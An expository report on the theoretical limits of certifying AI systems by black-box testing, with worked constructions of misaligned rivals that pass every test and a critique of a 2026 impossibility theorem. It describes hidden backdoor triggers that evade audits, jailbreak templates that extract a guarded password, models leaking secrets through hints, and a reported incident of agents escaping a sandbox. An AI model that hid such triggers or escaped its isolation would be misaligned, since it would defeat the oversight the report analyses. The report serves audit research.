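# Why a limited number of tests cannot certify how an AI system behaves on every input

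## What it means to certify an AI system by testing it

Certifying an AI system means examining it and then assuring people who have not examined it that it has a stated property. For example, a certifier might state that a medical chatbot never recommends a lethal dose, or that a coding agent never deletes files outside its own folder. Much of the evidence for such statements comes from testing, in which companies and outside auditors give the system some inputs, check the outputs, and infer from them how the system behaves on inputs they did not try.

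People questioned that last step long before modern AI. In a line programmers still quote, Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Whether this is right for a given AI system depends on what the certifier wants to claim and how much they know before the first test.

### The system as a function

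The usual first step is to treat the system as a mathematical function f: X → Y, which takes an input x and returns an output f(x). *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), which proves an impossibility theorem about certification, writes this function as f_θ, where θ stands for the system's parameters. In a neural network, these are the weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts and which determine how the network computes an output from an input. The *input domain* X is the set of all inputs the system could receive. A *query* is one input given to the system, together with the observed output.

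Real assistants may not seem to fit this description, because each answer in a conversation depends on what came before and because they choose their words partly at random. *A General Testability Theory* (Rodríguez, Llana and Rabanal, 2013), which covers software of any kind, handles both. It treats a whole sequence of messages as a single input. This assumes a reliable reset between tests, so that one test does not affect the next. Opening a new chat is enough, unless the assistant keeps a memory across chats. To handle randomness, it treats f(x) as the set of outputs that the system might give. This makes testing harder, because a system that can answer either b or c may keep answering b however many times the tester repeats the question. Assuming one answer per input is simpler and makes the tester's task easier.

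Before testing starts, the certifier knows something about the system, perhaps only that it is a neural network of a certain size. The *model class* is the set of all systems that fit this knowledge, and the tested system could be any of them. Here, *aligned* means only that a system has the property to be certified, and *misaligned* means that it doesn't. Testing has to determine whether the system is aligned, but not which system in the class it is. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a drinks machine with two buttons, which is correct if one button always yields orange juice and the other always lemon, regardless of which button yields which.

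A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a system and either certifies it or declines to. It may be a computer program or a team of auditors following a protocol, and what it can certify depends heavily on its access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines *black-box* access as the ability to choose inputs and see the outputs. *White-box* access is full access to the system, including its weights, the intermediate values inside the network, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access lies in between. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to materials such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which can narrow the model class without any queries. When the paper was written, voluntary outside audits of the leading proprietary systems had relied mainly on black-box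 access.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four levels of assurance, each giving auditors deeper access than the one before. The lowest level allows a few weeks of mostly black-box work. Full white-box access begins only at the third level, which they judged not yet feasible in January 2026.

### Three claims about a password

Suppose a company gives its assistant a password to store and tells it never to reveal the password to anyone who has not already supplied it. Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) built 500 test scenarios around a rule of this kind in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. Under the password part of such a rule, the output must not contain the password unless the user's input does. A program can check any one answer by searching it for the password. But the assistant satisfies the rule only if it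 holds on every input in the domain, which makes the rule a *universal property*.

A certifier who has sent 500 requests and never seen the assistant reveal the password can say "it passed these tests". That claim stays true whatever the assistant does on other inputs, because it only reports what happened. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar wording for their lowest level of audit: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", along with the length of the evaluation and the kind of access the auditors had.

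A more ambitious certifier might say "it fails on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from distribution D". Here D assigns a probability to each input, for instance according to the mix of requests that customers actually send, and the claim is that

Pr[f breaks the rule on x] ≤ ε, for x drawn at random from D.

The probability on the left is the *failure rate*. The remaining claim, "it never fails", means that f keeps the rule on every x in X, regardless of the distribution.

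An assistant that never fails has a failure rate of zero under any D and will pass any test, but passing a test does not show that an assistant never fails. Several of the models that Sam and colleagues tested kept the secret on all 500 plain unauthorized requests, but one of these revealed it on most of them when the researchers wrapped each request in a template urging the model to disregard the rule. A small ε can also allow many failures. If the failure rate is one in a million and the assistant handles ten million conversations a day, the company should expect ten leaks a day. Moreover, someone who wants the password will search for requests that work instead of drawing them from D. Even if the failure rate is exactly zero, the assistant may still fail on inputs to which D assigns zero probability.

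*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they provide. Ad hoc tests are at level 1 and a standardized test set is at level 2, while only at level 9 is there a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 9 also includes formal proof that this probability is zero, relative to a model of the system's surroundings. The category is a little too broad for this report, because promising that a system's chance of failure is at most one in a million is different from promising that it will never fail.

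The three claims mean little until we define "reveal." Sam and colleagues scored only the final answers, and found that the reasoning some models write beforehand often contained the secret. That reasoning is part of the output if users can read it.

Hints are harder to check for. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories. But for five of the models, a second reader who was shown two stories and asked which one went with a given word chose correctly 64 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the secret was "violin", one model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". A verifier that searches for the exact word would pass all of these stories. Real passwords are presumably safer in this respect,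 because a random string of characters has no theme to hint at, but an assistant could still spell one backwards or give out its first half.

### What to ask of a verifier

Once the property is settled, a verifier can go wrong by certifying a misaligned system or by failing to certify an aligned one. *Soundness* means that it never makes the first mistake, and *completeness* means that it never makes the second.

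Soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. A verifier that never certifies any system is sound, and one that always certifies is complete. Both finish instantly, but neither is useful. In Agarwal's toy example, an aligned system must give the wanted output on at least 95 percent of inputs, yet the verifier that always certifies passes a system that does so on only 1 percent. A sound verifier's refusal to certify a system proves little by itself, because the system may be aligned and the verifier unable to establish it.

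(The vocabulary is not uniform. Rodríguez and colleagues use "soundness" for the guarantee that testing does not mistake a correct system for an incorrect one, and "exhaustiveness" for roughly what Agarwal calls soundness. Anyone reading a certificate should check which of the two errors the word excludes.)

If the input domain is finite, trying every input is both sound and complete, but it can take too long. The verifier must therefore also be *tractable*, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size n of the system. We can think of n as the number of bits needed to write down the system's weights. Polynomial growth means that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. In exponential growth, n is in the exponent, as in 2ⁿ.

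| Size n | n² | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At n = 10, n³ and 2ⁿ are about equal. At n = 100, a computer that takes a billion steps a second would finish n³ steps in a thousandth of a second but need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ. Equating "polynomial" with "practical" is only a rule of thumb, since a procedure that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, and some procedures that are exponential in the worst case run quickly on the cases people care about. It is exactly true, however, that a tractable verifier can make only polynomially many queries, because every query takes at least one step.

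### How many inputs there are

Theorists often assume that a system has infinitely many possible inputs, because it follows immediately that no finite list of tests can cover them all. This is true of some systems, such as those that accept prompts of any length. A model with a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible inputs, but there are far too many to test, so theorists treat the number as infinite for convenience.

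The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's line overstates the case when a function has few possible inputs, because trying them all proves the function correct. It adds that tests always show whether a function is correct on the inputs tested. A claim can also be narrowed until every input it covers can be tested. For example, "Works for any date within 10,000 years of today" covers about 7.3 million dates, and a computer can test them all.

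Dijkstra's example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and at tens of microseconds each, he estimated that trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Modern hardware doing a billion multiplications a second would take about seven months, and a thousand such machines working in parallel would take five hours. But a 64-bit multiplier has 2¹²⁸ pairs to check, which would take one machine about 10²² years at the same speed, and a million machines about 10¹⁶ years.

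A language model is much further out of reach. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵ choices for each position, so the number of prompts exactly 1,000 tokens long, a page or two of text, is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

A trillion machines, each trying a trillion prompts a second for a trillion years, would get through about 3 × 10⁴³ of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, but leaving those out would still leave too many to test. If only two tokens made sense at each position, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, or about 10³⁰¹. Gibberish can also be harmful. One of the attacks that Sam and colleagues used appends a string of characters that a search algorithm has optimized to make the model comply.

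The assistant's answers to these prompts matter even though it will never receive most of them. Dijkstra made the same point about his multiplier, which would perform practically none of its possible multiplications in its working life. He argued that people still require every one to be right because they do not know in advance which few will come up.

### The barrier, and three ways to respond

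A verifier that sees only a system's answers, and has time to test only a small part of the input domain, cannot tell an aligned system from a misaligned one that gives the same answers to the verifier's queries. If the model class contains such a pair, the verifier must either certify both systems, which violates soundness, or certify neither, which violates completeness.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses Agarwal's theorem to argue that a general certificate of alignment is out of reach, but grants that the theorem does not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. A certifier can therefore assume more about the system. Every justified assumption removes members from the model class, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that in some cases this reduces the number of tests needed from infinite to finite.

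The certifier can also *read the weights* rather than rely on the system's answers alone. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra urged programmers to do the equivalent by studying a mechanism's internal structure until they could argue that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. He admitted that this often takes too much reasoning, and for neural networks the corresponding problem is the amount of computation.

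The certifier can instead claim that the system's failure rate is at most ε under a stated distribution of inputs, rather than that it never fails. Random tests can support this weaker claim, with a known risk of error, even when they cover almost none of the possible inputs.

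## Checking whether a misaligned system could pass the same tests

An *indistinguishable misaligned model* is a misaligned system that gives the same answer as some aligned system to every query a verifier makes. The surest way to find out whether the model class contains one is to try to build one, starting from a record of the verifier's queries.

### From a record of queries to a rival system

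The four-step procedure applies to a black-box verifier that is *deterministic*, meaning that the answers it has received so far fully determine what it does next.

1. Run the verifier on an aligned system f. Write down the *transcript*, which lists the queries in order with the answer to each, and let S be the set of inputs in it.
2. Pick an input z outside S at which some output would break the property.
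3. Define a second system g that gives the same output as f on every input except z, and on z gives an output that breaks the property.
4. Run the verifier on g.

The verifier must reach the same verdict on g as on f. Its first query is the same both times because it has no answers yet. That query lies in S, where f and g agree, so the answer is the same too. Given the same first answer, the verifier makes the same second query, which also lies in S, and so on to the end. The two transcripts are therefore identical, and a black-box verifier can base its verdict only on the transcript. Whichever verdict it gives is wrong for one of the two systems, so the verifier cannot be both sound and complete.

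Suppose an auditor can send 500 requests to the assistant that guards a password, and reads each reply before choosing the next request. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, calls this an *adaptive* test. In a *preset* test, the tester fixes every input in advance. Adaptive testing is often better because the auditor can follow up on hints. If the assistant wavers when someone writes to it in French, for example, the auditor can send more requests in French. But suppose f firmly refused all 500 requests. Then g refuses the same 500 in the same words and reveals the password only in reply to some request the auditor never sent, so its replies give the auditor no hint to follow up.

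We can choose z after looking at the queries because soundness is a guarantee about every misaligned system in the model class, and g was in that class before the auditor sent any queries. We use the record only to find g.

More computing power doesn't help either. Agarwal points out that the obstacle would remain even if P = NP, which would mean that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The auditor can't tell the two systems apart by analyzing the 500 replies for longer, because both systems give the same replies.

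Numerical analysts use the same argument when they ask how well an algorithm can estimate a whole function from its values at a few points. *The power of random information for numerical approximation and integration* (2022) describes a *fooling function*, which equals zero at every sample point but is nonzero somewhere else. The algorithm receives the same zeros for this function and its negative, so it returns the same estimate for both. For at least one of them, the estimate must be wrong by at least the size of the fooling function.

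### When a sound verifier can certify nothing

By Agarwal's theorem, a sound and tractable verifier rejects at least one aligned system. A company could tolerate rare rejections, but the argument often proves a stronger result. Suppose that for any aligned system f in the model class and any set S of inputs small enough for the verifier to query, the class also contains a misaligned system that agrees with f on all of S.

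Suppose the verifier certifies some system. If that system is misaligned, the verifier is not sound. If it is aligned, there is a misaligned system with the same transcript, which the verifier also certifies, so again the verifier is not sound. A sound verifier of this kind therefore never certifies any system, which makes it no more useful than one that runs no tests and certifies nothing.

Making the system safer would not change this. Even if f is perfect, the tests cannot certify it, because a different, misaligned system could give the same answers.

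The answers fit f and g equally well, so a certifier needs other evidence to remove g from the model class, such as knowledge of how the company trained the system. It may well be true that g is absurd and nobody would ever build it, but the certifier has to show this with evidence other than the answers.

Testing can still justify refusing to certify a system, because a single input on which the system breaks the rule proves it misaligned. Dijkstra observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, illustrate this with the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation beforehand, but the agents got out by combining vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

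Kang and Kim also prove that, for programs in general, a better search for failures, such as an AI trained on every known attack, would not remove the difficulty. A better search finds more of the existing failures within a given budget, but a run of failed attacks looks the same whether no successful attack exists or the search hasn't found one yet.

### Three rivals made from ordinary parts

The system g defined above equals f except at one point. This definition is mathematically valid, but it doesn't establish whether any system in the model class computes such a function. If the class contains only systems of a certain form, g must have that form too. Ordinary formulas and small neural networks can compute such a function.

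**A polynomial.** Suppose that a controller takes a sensor reading between 0 and 6 and sets a dose in milligrams, which must never exceed 10. The aligned controller f always gives 5. A tester tries the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gets 5 each time, and certifies the controller. For queries x₁, ..., xₙ, define

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)...(x − xₙ).

At each query, one bracket is zero, so the added term vanishes and g equals f. At any other point z, no bracket is zero, so we can choose c to give g(z) any value we like. In the example, the five brackets multiply to about −1.41 at a reading of 2.5. Setting c = −10 adds about 14 to the dose there and brings it to 19.

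This rival differs from f at every reading the tester did not try, so one more query at any of them would expose it. But after a sixth query we can add a sixth bracket to the formula, and the new rival will pass all six. Each added bracket raises the polynomial's degree, though, so a tester who knows in advance that the degree is below n can rule out such a rival with n queries.

**A bump.** Neural networks can hide a failure much more neatly. Many of them consist largely of *ReLU units*. Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we write ρ(z) for the larger of 0 and z, then three units are enough for a triangular bump, for which *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the formula

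hat(x) = 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − 1/2) + 2ρ(x − 1).

All three terms are zero for x ≤ 0. Between 0 and 1/2, the first term rises with slope 2 and reaches 1. Between 1/2 and 1, the second term makes the sum fall at the same rate, back to 0. For x ≥ 1, the third term cancels the other two. For a bump of height h between neighboring queries a and b, we use h · hat((x − a)/(b − a)).

Between the readings 2 and 3, a bump of height 15 gives the controller

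g(x) = 5 + 30ρ(x − 2) − 60ρ(x − 2.5) + 30ρ(x − 3).

At a reading of 2.5, only the first unit is active, so the dose is 5 + 30 × 0.5 = 20. At a reading of 4, all three units are active, so the dose is 5 + 60 − 90 + 30 = 5. The dose is above the limit for readings between about 2.17 and 2.83, and exactly 5 for readings below 2 or above 3.

| Reading | Tested? | Aligned f | Polynomial rival | Bump rival |
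|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | no | 5 | 19.1 | 20 |
| 3 | yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3.5 | no | 5 | −9.1 | 5 |
| 4 | yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4.5 | no | 5 | 37.8 | 5 |
| 5 | yes | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A sixth query at 4.5 would reveal the polynomial but not the bump. A query at 2.5 would reveal the bump, but another bump of the same height fits between 2 and 2.5 if its sides are twice as steep. If the tester spaces the queries a thousandth apart, a bump of that height needs sides with a slope of 30,000, so the tester can rule it out if they know the output can't change that fast.

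Limiting the size of individual weights is much less effective, because the weights multiply across a network's layers. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) calculates how many samples it takes to reconstruct an unknown network to a given accuracy on every input. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units, and no weight larger than 2, any method that can reconstruct every such network to within 1/1024 needs more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The number of samples grows exponentially with both the number of inputs and the number of layers.

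This number is relevant to certification even though reconstructing a network is usually harder than certifying one property of it. The proof works by hiding a bump between the sample points, so that the learner cannot tell the network from one that always outputs zero. A tester who only had to certify that the output never leaves a narrow band around zero would have to rule out the same bumps.

Bumps also arise without anyone planting them. In one example from Berner and colleagues, a network trained on 1,000 evenly spread samples of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 but an error of 0.19 at its worst point. The lower bound concerns the worst case, and they leave open whether most networks in such a class are this hard to determine from samples.

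**A single neuron.** Many inputs are strings of bits rather than measurements on a continuous scale. Choose a secret string a of d bits, and let a ReLU unit compute

relu(matches with a − (d − 1)),

where relu is the function ρ from above and "matches" is the number of positions in which the input agrees with a. If the input is a itself, there are d matches and the unit outputs d − (d − 1) = 1. Any other input has at most d − 1 matches, so the total is zero or negative and the unit outputs 0.

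Counting matches takes no extra machinery. The unit gives weight +1 to each position where a has a 1 and weight −1 to each position where a has a 0. For a = 1011, it computes relu(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2). The input 1011 gives 1 − 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. The input 1111 gives 0, and so does 1001. (Berner and colleagues build their bumps in many dimensions in the same way, with a score for closeness in each coordinate instead of a count of matching bits.)

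Suppose a system is aligned if it never outputs 1. The model class contains one aligned neuron, whose weights are all zero, and one misaligned neuron for each possible secret string. When the tester examines the aligned neuron, each new query returns 0 and rules out only the misaligned neuron whose secret string was tried. After 2ᵈ − 1 different queries, one misaligned neuron is still possible, so a sound verifier cannot certify the aligned neuron until it has tried all 2ᵈ strings.

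For d = 4 that is 16 queries, but for d = 100 it is 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is far too many to try. Yet the neuron has only 100 weights, each +1 or −1, and one constant, which together take little more than 100 bits to write down. The number of queries is therefore exponential in the size of the system, and no tractable black-box verifier can make them all. Anyone who can read the weights can get the secret string immediately from their signs.

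Tests cannot cover the whole domain here, even though it is finite. Kang and Kim make this point about computers in general. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, but real machines have billions of bits, so nobody can check every state.

The neuron does nothing harmful by itself, but someone could connect it to a capable assistant so that an output of 1 switches on a forbidden behavior. A hundred bits is about the length of a 13-character password. Security researchers call a planted trigger of this kind a *backdoor*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) cites two studies that document a wide range of backdoors in language models.

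### Combination locks

The secret string can arrive in parts. In 1956, E. F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine from its responses alone. His machines have a fixed number of states, and each input may move the machine from one state to another. A telephone, for example, moves from idle to sounding a dial tone when someone lifts the handset.

One of these machines works like a combination lock. It has n states in a row and starts in the first. In each state except the last, one particular input moves it a step forward, and every other input sends it back to the start. It reaches the last state only after receiving the right n − 1 inputs in succession. Yannakakis credits Moore with showing that identifying such a machine requires trying every combination.

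In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) used the lock to show how hard it is to certify a simple property. A machine *deadlocks* if it reaches a state from which no input is possible. In their version, the last state is a deadlock. The tester knows the p possible inputs and that the machine has at most n states, and can reset it at will. After each input, the tester learns only whether the machine accepted it. They proved that a deterministic tester needs on the order of pⁿ⁻¹ moves to determine whether the machine can deadlock.

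The proof swaps one machine for another, as the four-step procedure did. Suppose the real machine accepts every input in every state, so it never deadlocks, and the tester declares it free of deadlock after fewer than pⁿ⁻¹ moves. There are pⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of length n − 1, and each move can complete at most one of them, the one formed by the latest n − 1 inputs. So the tester never entered at least one combination. Now suppose the machine were replaced with a lock that has this combination. The lock would have accepted every input the tester tried, just as the real machine did, so the tester would have wrongly declared it free of deadlock.

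With ten inputs and seven states, the combination has six digits and the bound is 10⁶ moves, or about eleven and a half days at one move a second. Each additional state multiplies the time by ten, so with 13 states it is more than 30,000 years.

Someone who has the machine's state diagram doesn't need to run experiments. For seven states and ten inputs, the diagram fits in a table of 70 entries, each giving the next state or marking the input as impossible. The reader looks for a row in which every input is impossible, then checks whether the arrows lead there from the start. The arrows also show the combination. Peled and colleagues note that, in general, a computer given a full description of both the machine and the property can do this kind of check with very little memory, and therefore in polynomial time.

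Knowing the combination helps a tester nearly as much as having the diagram. Six moves bring the seven-state lock to its last state, and ten more confirm that it accepts nothing there. These sixteen moves prove that the lock has a deadlock, whereas proving that a machine of the same size has none takes about a million.

Peled and colleagues prove that the same bound applies not only to deadlock but to checking general properties of an unknown machine, even when the property is very simple. But they call the locks "rather pathological, worst case examples" and prove that the average machine is much easier to test. If the machine's next state and output for each input are chosen at random, a test of polynomial length will, for almost all machines, find an error if there is one.

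That helps testers find errors, but it helps less with certification. A tester who finds no error and wants to be certain still has to allow for states they haven't seen. The amount of testing needed grows exponentially with the difference between the largest number of states the machine might have and the number it actually has. Yannakakis finds the same exponential growth in tests of whether a machine matches a known design, where each possible extra state multiplies the length of the test by the number of inputs. With ten inputs and three possible extra states, the test is a thousand times as long.

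AI systems also probably don't resemble random machines in this respect. The assistant that reveals its secret only to users who supply the right password is a combination lock by design. An auditor who doesn't know the password sees only refusals and cannot tell what the assistant would do if given the password.

### Testers that choose at random

The four-step procedure relied on the verifier being deterministic. If a tester picks queries at random, nobody can write down S in advance and place the failure outside it. This randomness helps a little, by an amount we can calculate.

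Let the domain have N inputs, and for each input a, let g_a be the rival that agrees with f everywhere except at a. The tester makes at most q queries and may use both randomness and earlier answers to choose them. Let h(a) be the probability that the tester queries a when run on f. The sum of h(a) over all N inputs is the expected number of different inputs the tester queries, which is at most q. The average of h(a) is therefore at most q/N, so at least one input a has h(a) ≤ q/N.

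When the tester runs on g_a instead, it gets the same answers as from f until it queries a, so its chance of querying a is still h(a). Hence *q queries find one hidden point among N with probability at most q/N*, both on average over all possible locations and for the location the tester is least likely to query. For inputs of 100 bits and a trillion queries, the chance is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹. A 50% chance would require querying half of all inputs, or about 6 × 10²⁹ queries.

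Some input a has h(a) at most q/N. The tester can behave differently on f and g_a only if it queries a, so its probabilities of certifying the two systems differ by at most q/N. If it certifies the aligned f 99 percent of the time, it also certifies the misaligned g_a 99 percent of the time, to within a difference far too small to measure. Conversely, a tester that certifies each misaligned system with a probability of at most 1 percent can certify f with a probability of at most 1 percent plus q/N. Allowing chance and a small risk of error therefore barely changes the conclusion that a sound verifier certifies nothing.

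Srivastava proves a more general bound for failures on a randomly placed set of inputs instead of at one point. If each query has probability ε of landing in the set, then the probability that at least one of m queries lands in it is at most mε, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. The bound for a single point is the case ε = 1/N. When ε is larger, mε becomes significant after fewer queries, which is why random tests can support a claim about a failure rate.

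Berner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for continuous inputs. They lay out a regular grid of possible bumps, fine enough for the number of samples that at least half of the bumps contain no sampled point, whichever points the tester picks. A bump chosen at random from the grid therefore has at least a 50% chance of being missed, even if the sampling is adaptive or randomized.

All these bounds are on the number of queries, and they would hold even for a tester with unlimited time to think between queries. Srivastava proves a further limit using cryptography. Under standard assumptions, there are unsafe systems that no efficient black-box tester can distinguish from safe ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

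## Checking what the 2026 impossibility theorem assumes

The impossibility theorem about certification first appeared in March 2026 in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026). In May, Agarwal replaced that paper with the latest version, *No Certificate for Alignment*. Its Theorem 2, the statistical barrier, is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. The proof is only a few lines long and easy to check by hand, but it has a gap and covers fewer verifiers than the theorem's wording suggests.

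### What changed between March and May

In the March version, the three properties that no verifier could combine were soundness, *generality* and tractability. In the abstract, "generality" meant that verification covers the full input domain, but in the proofs it meant that the verifier certifies every aligned system, and at one point Agarwal writes "completeness (Generality)". These requirements differ because a verifier can cover the whole domain and still fail to certify many aligned systems. The May version requires completeness instead, which removes the ambiguity.

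The March argument also relied on three barriers. The computational barrier was that checking a property on all inputs is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for some stronger architectures. The representational barrier was that a system's behavior does not reveal its internal goals. The informational barrier was that finitely many observations do not determine whether a property holds for infinitely many inputs.

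The representational barrier fails for any property of a system's outputs. It starts from the fact that reordering a network's hidden neurons, and rewiring the weights to match, leaves every output unchanged. The original and reordered networks therefore also agree on unfamiliar inputs, which contradicts Agarwal's argument that one could be aligned and the other not because they might behave differently on those inputs. Her evidence came from systems that agree only on their training data. One case, which illustrates the informational barrier well, involved agents trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. They learned to run to the end instead of fetching the coin. During training nobody could tell them from agents that sought the coin, but they behaved differently once the coin was elsewhere.

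The informational barrier became Theorem 2. In March it was used to show that a general and tractable verifier cannot be sound, and in May to show that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Both results mean that no verifier has all three properties.

### Assumption 2 and the three steps of the proof

Agarwal gives each system an alignment score, A*(θ), and counts the system as aligned if the score reaches a set level. Her Assumption 2 is that for every finite set S of inputs, the model class contains two systems with

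f_θ₁(x) = f_θ₂(x) for every x in S, but A*(θ₁) ≠ A*(θ₂).

The proof then runs as follows.

1. A tractable verifier has time for only polynomially many queries, so the set S of inputs it tries is finite.
2. By Assumption 2, two systems agree on S and have different scores. Without loss of generality, one is aligned and the other is misaligned.
3. The verifier gets the same answers from both systems, so it reaches the same verdict on both. If it certifies them, it is not sound. If it declines them, it is not complete.

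Step 3 swaps one system for another, which any tester can do from a record of queries. The problem is in step 2, because two different scores can fall on the same side of the required level. If the level is 0.95, systems scoring 0.98 and 0.99 are both aligned, so a verifier makes no mistake by treating them alike. The proof needs the stronger assumption that for every finite S, the class contains an aligned system and a misaligned one that agree on S.

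With this repair, the assumption contains almost the whole conclusion. For a tester who fixes all the inputs in advance, "every finite set of tests gives the same answers for some aligned system and some misaligned one" means the same as "no finite set of tests separates the aligned systems from the misaligned ones." The proof adds only that a tractable verifier makes finitely many queries. It doesn't use the polynomial bound on their number, so the verifier need not be tractable. The same three steps would rule out a verifier that takes 2ⁿ steps, since it also makes finitely many queries.

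The assumption is false on a finite domain, such as the set of prompts for a language model with a maximum prompt length. S can then be the whole domain, in which case two systems that agree on S agree on every input. To get a barrier on a finite domain, we have to count queries, as in the example of the neuron with a secret string.

The main task, then, is to show that a particular model class satisfies the assumption, because only some do. Agarwal cites Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) for an impossibility, but Valiant's main result is that some nontrivial classes of concepts can be learned in a polynomial number of steps.

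### One query at a known boundary

Agarwal's own example is a good place to test the theorem. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and each system has one parameter:

f_θ(x) = 1 if x exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise.

A system returns the wanted output, 1, on a share 1 − θ of the inputs, and it is aligned if that share is at least 95 percent (θ ≤ 0.05). The system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, at 96 percent, and the one with θ = 0.06 is misaligned, at 94 percent. They differ only on inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06, so if a verifier tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, both return 1 every time.

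A tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can instead make a single query at x = 0.05. The tester certifies the system if the output is 1, which means that θ is below 0.05, and declines if the output is 0, which means that θ is 0.05 or more. The tester then never certifies a misaligned system, and the only aligned system rejected is the one with θ = 0.05.

The theorem still holds, strictly speaking, because rejecting even one aligned system violates completeness. More queries wouldn't let the tester certify that system, which has θ = 0.05. Whatever inputs above 0.05 the tester adds, some misaligned system has a threshold between 0.05 and the lowest of them, and it gives the same answers as the system with θ = 0.05. This will matter little to a company that wants a certificate, since it can aim for a threshold of 0.049.

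Even this exception disappears if the system instead outputs 1 when x is *at least* θ. A query at 0.05 then returns 1 exactly when θ ≤ 0.05, so one query gives a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable. Assumption 2 as written still holds, because any finite set of queries leaves intervals between the queried points, and two thresholds in the same interval give the same answers but have different scores. The changed example is therefore a counterexample to the theorem as written, and the gap in step 2 is more than a wording error.

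Agarwal also gives a *coverage bound* of 1/(2(n + 1)) for n queries. The n queries cut the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, so the longest is at least 1/(n + 1) long. All thresholds inside it produce the same answers. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned lies at its midpoint, half of these thresholds are aligned, and a sound verifier has to decline all of them. That half is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) long, which is 0.25 for one query and 0.05 for nine.

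With the boundary at 0.05 and one query at 0.05, the verifier rejects only a single point, which has length zero, rather than a stretch of length 0.25. The bound applies only if someone sets the boundary after the tester has fixed the queries. It was fair to choose a rival system's hidden failure after seeing the queries, because soundness is a guarantee about every system in the class, though not about every property. Moving the boundary changes what "aligned" means, and a certifier settles that before testing begins.

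Sometimes the tester doesn't know where the boundary is. Suppose "95 percent of inputs" refers to the requests that customers actually send, and nobody has measured these. If a tenth of them are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, then a system with θ = 0.005 already fails on 5 percent of requests, so the boundary is at 0.005 instead of 0.05. A tester who put the one query at 0.05 would certify systems that fail twice as often as the rule allows. The coverage bound is a reasonable warning for a tester in this position.

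### Letting each query depend on the last answer

The coverage bound also assumes that the tester fixes all the queries in advance. A tester who reads each answer before choosing the next input can halve the remaining interval every time. For θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 this works as follows:

- Queries at 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 return 1 from both systems.
- A query at 0.03125 returns 0 from both.
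- A query at 0.046875 returns 1 from the first system and 0 from the second.

After six queries, the tester knows that the first system's threshold is below 0.046875 and certifies that system. The second system needs a seventh query, at 0.0546875, which returns 0 and proves it misaligned. The tester did not need to know about 0.04 or 0.06 to find these inputs.

In general, n queries of this kind locate θ within an interval of length 2⁻ⁿ. With the best possible spacing, n fixed queries leave an interval of length 1/(n + 1).

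| Queries | Coverage bound | Interval left by fixed queries | Interval left by halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | about 0.002 |
| 19 | 0.025 | 0.05 | about 0.000002 |

At n = 9, the intervals have lengths 1/10 and 1/512. Even if the boundary falls in the middle of the smaller interval, the verifier rejects aligned thresholds over a length of only 1/1024, about a fiftieth of what the coverage bound would require.

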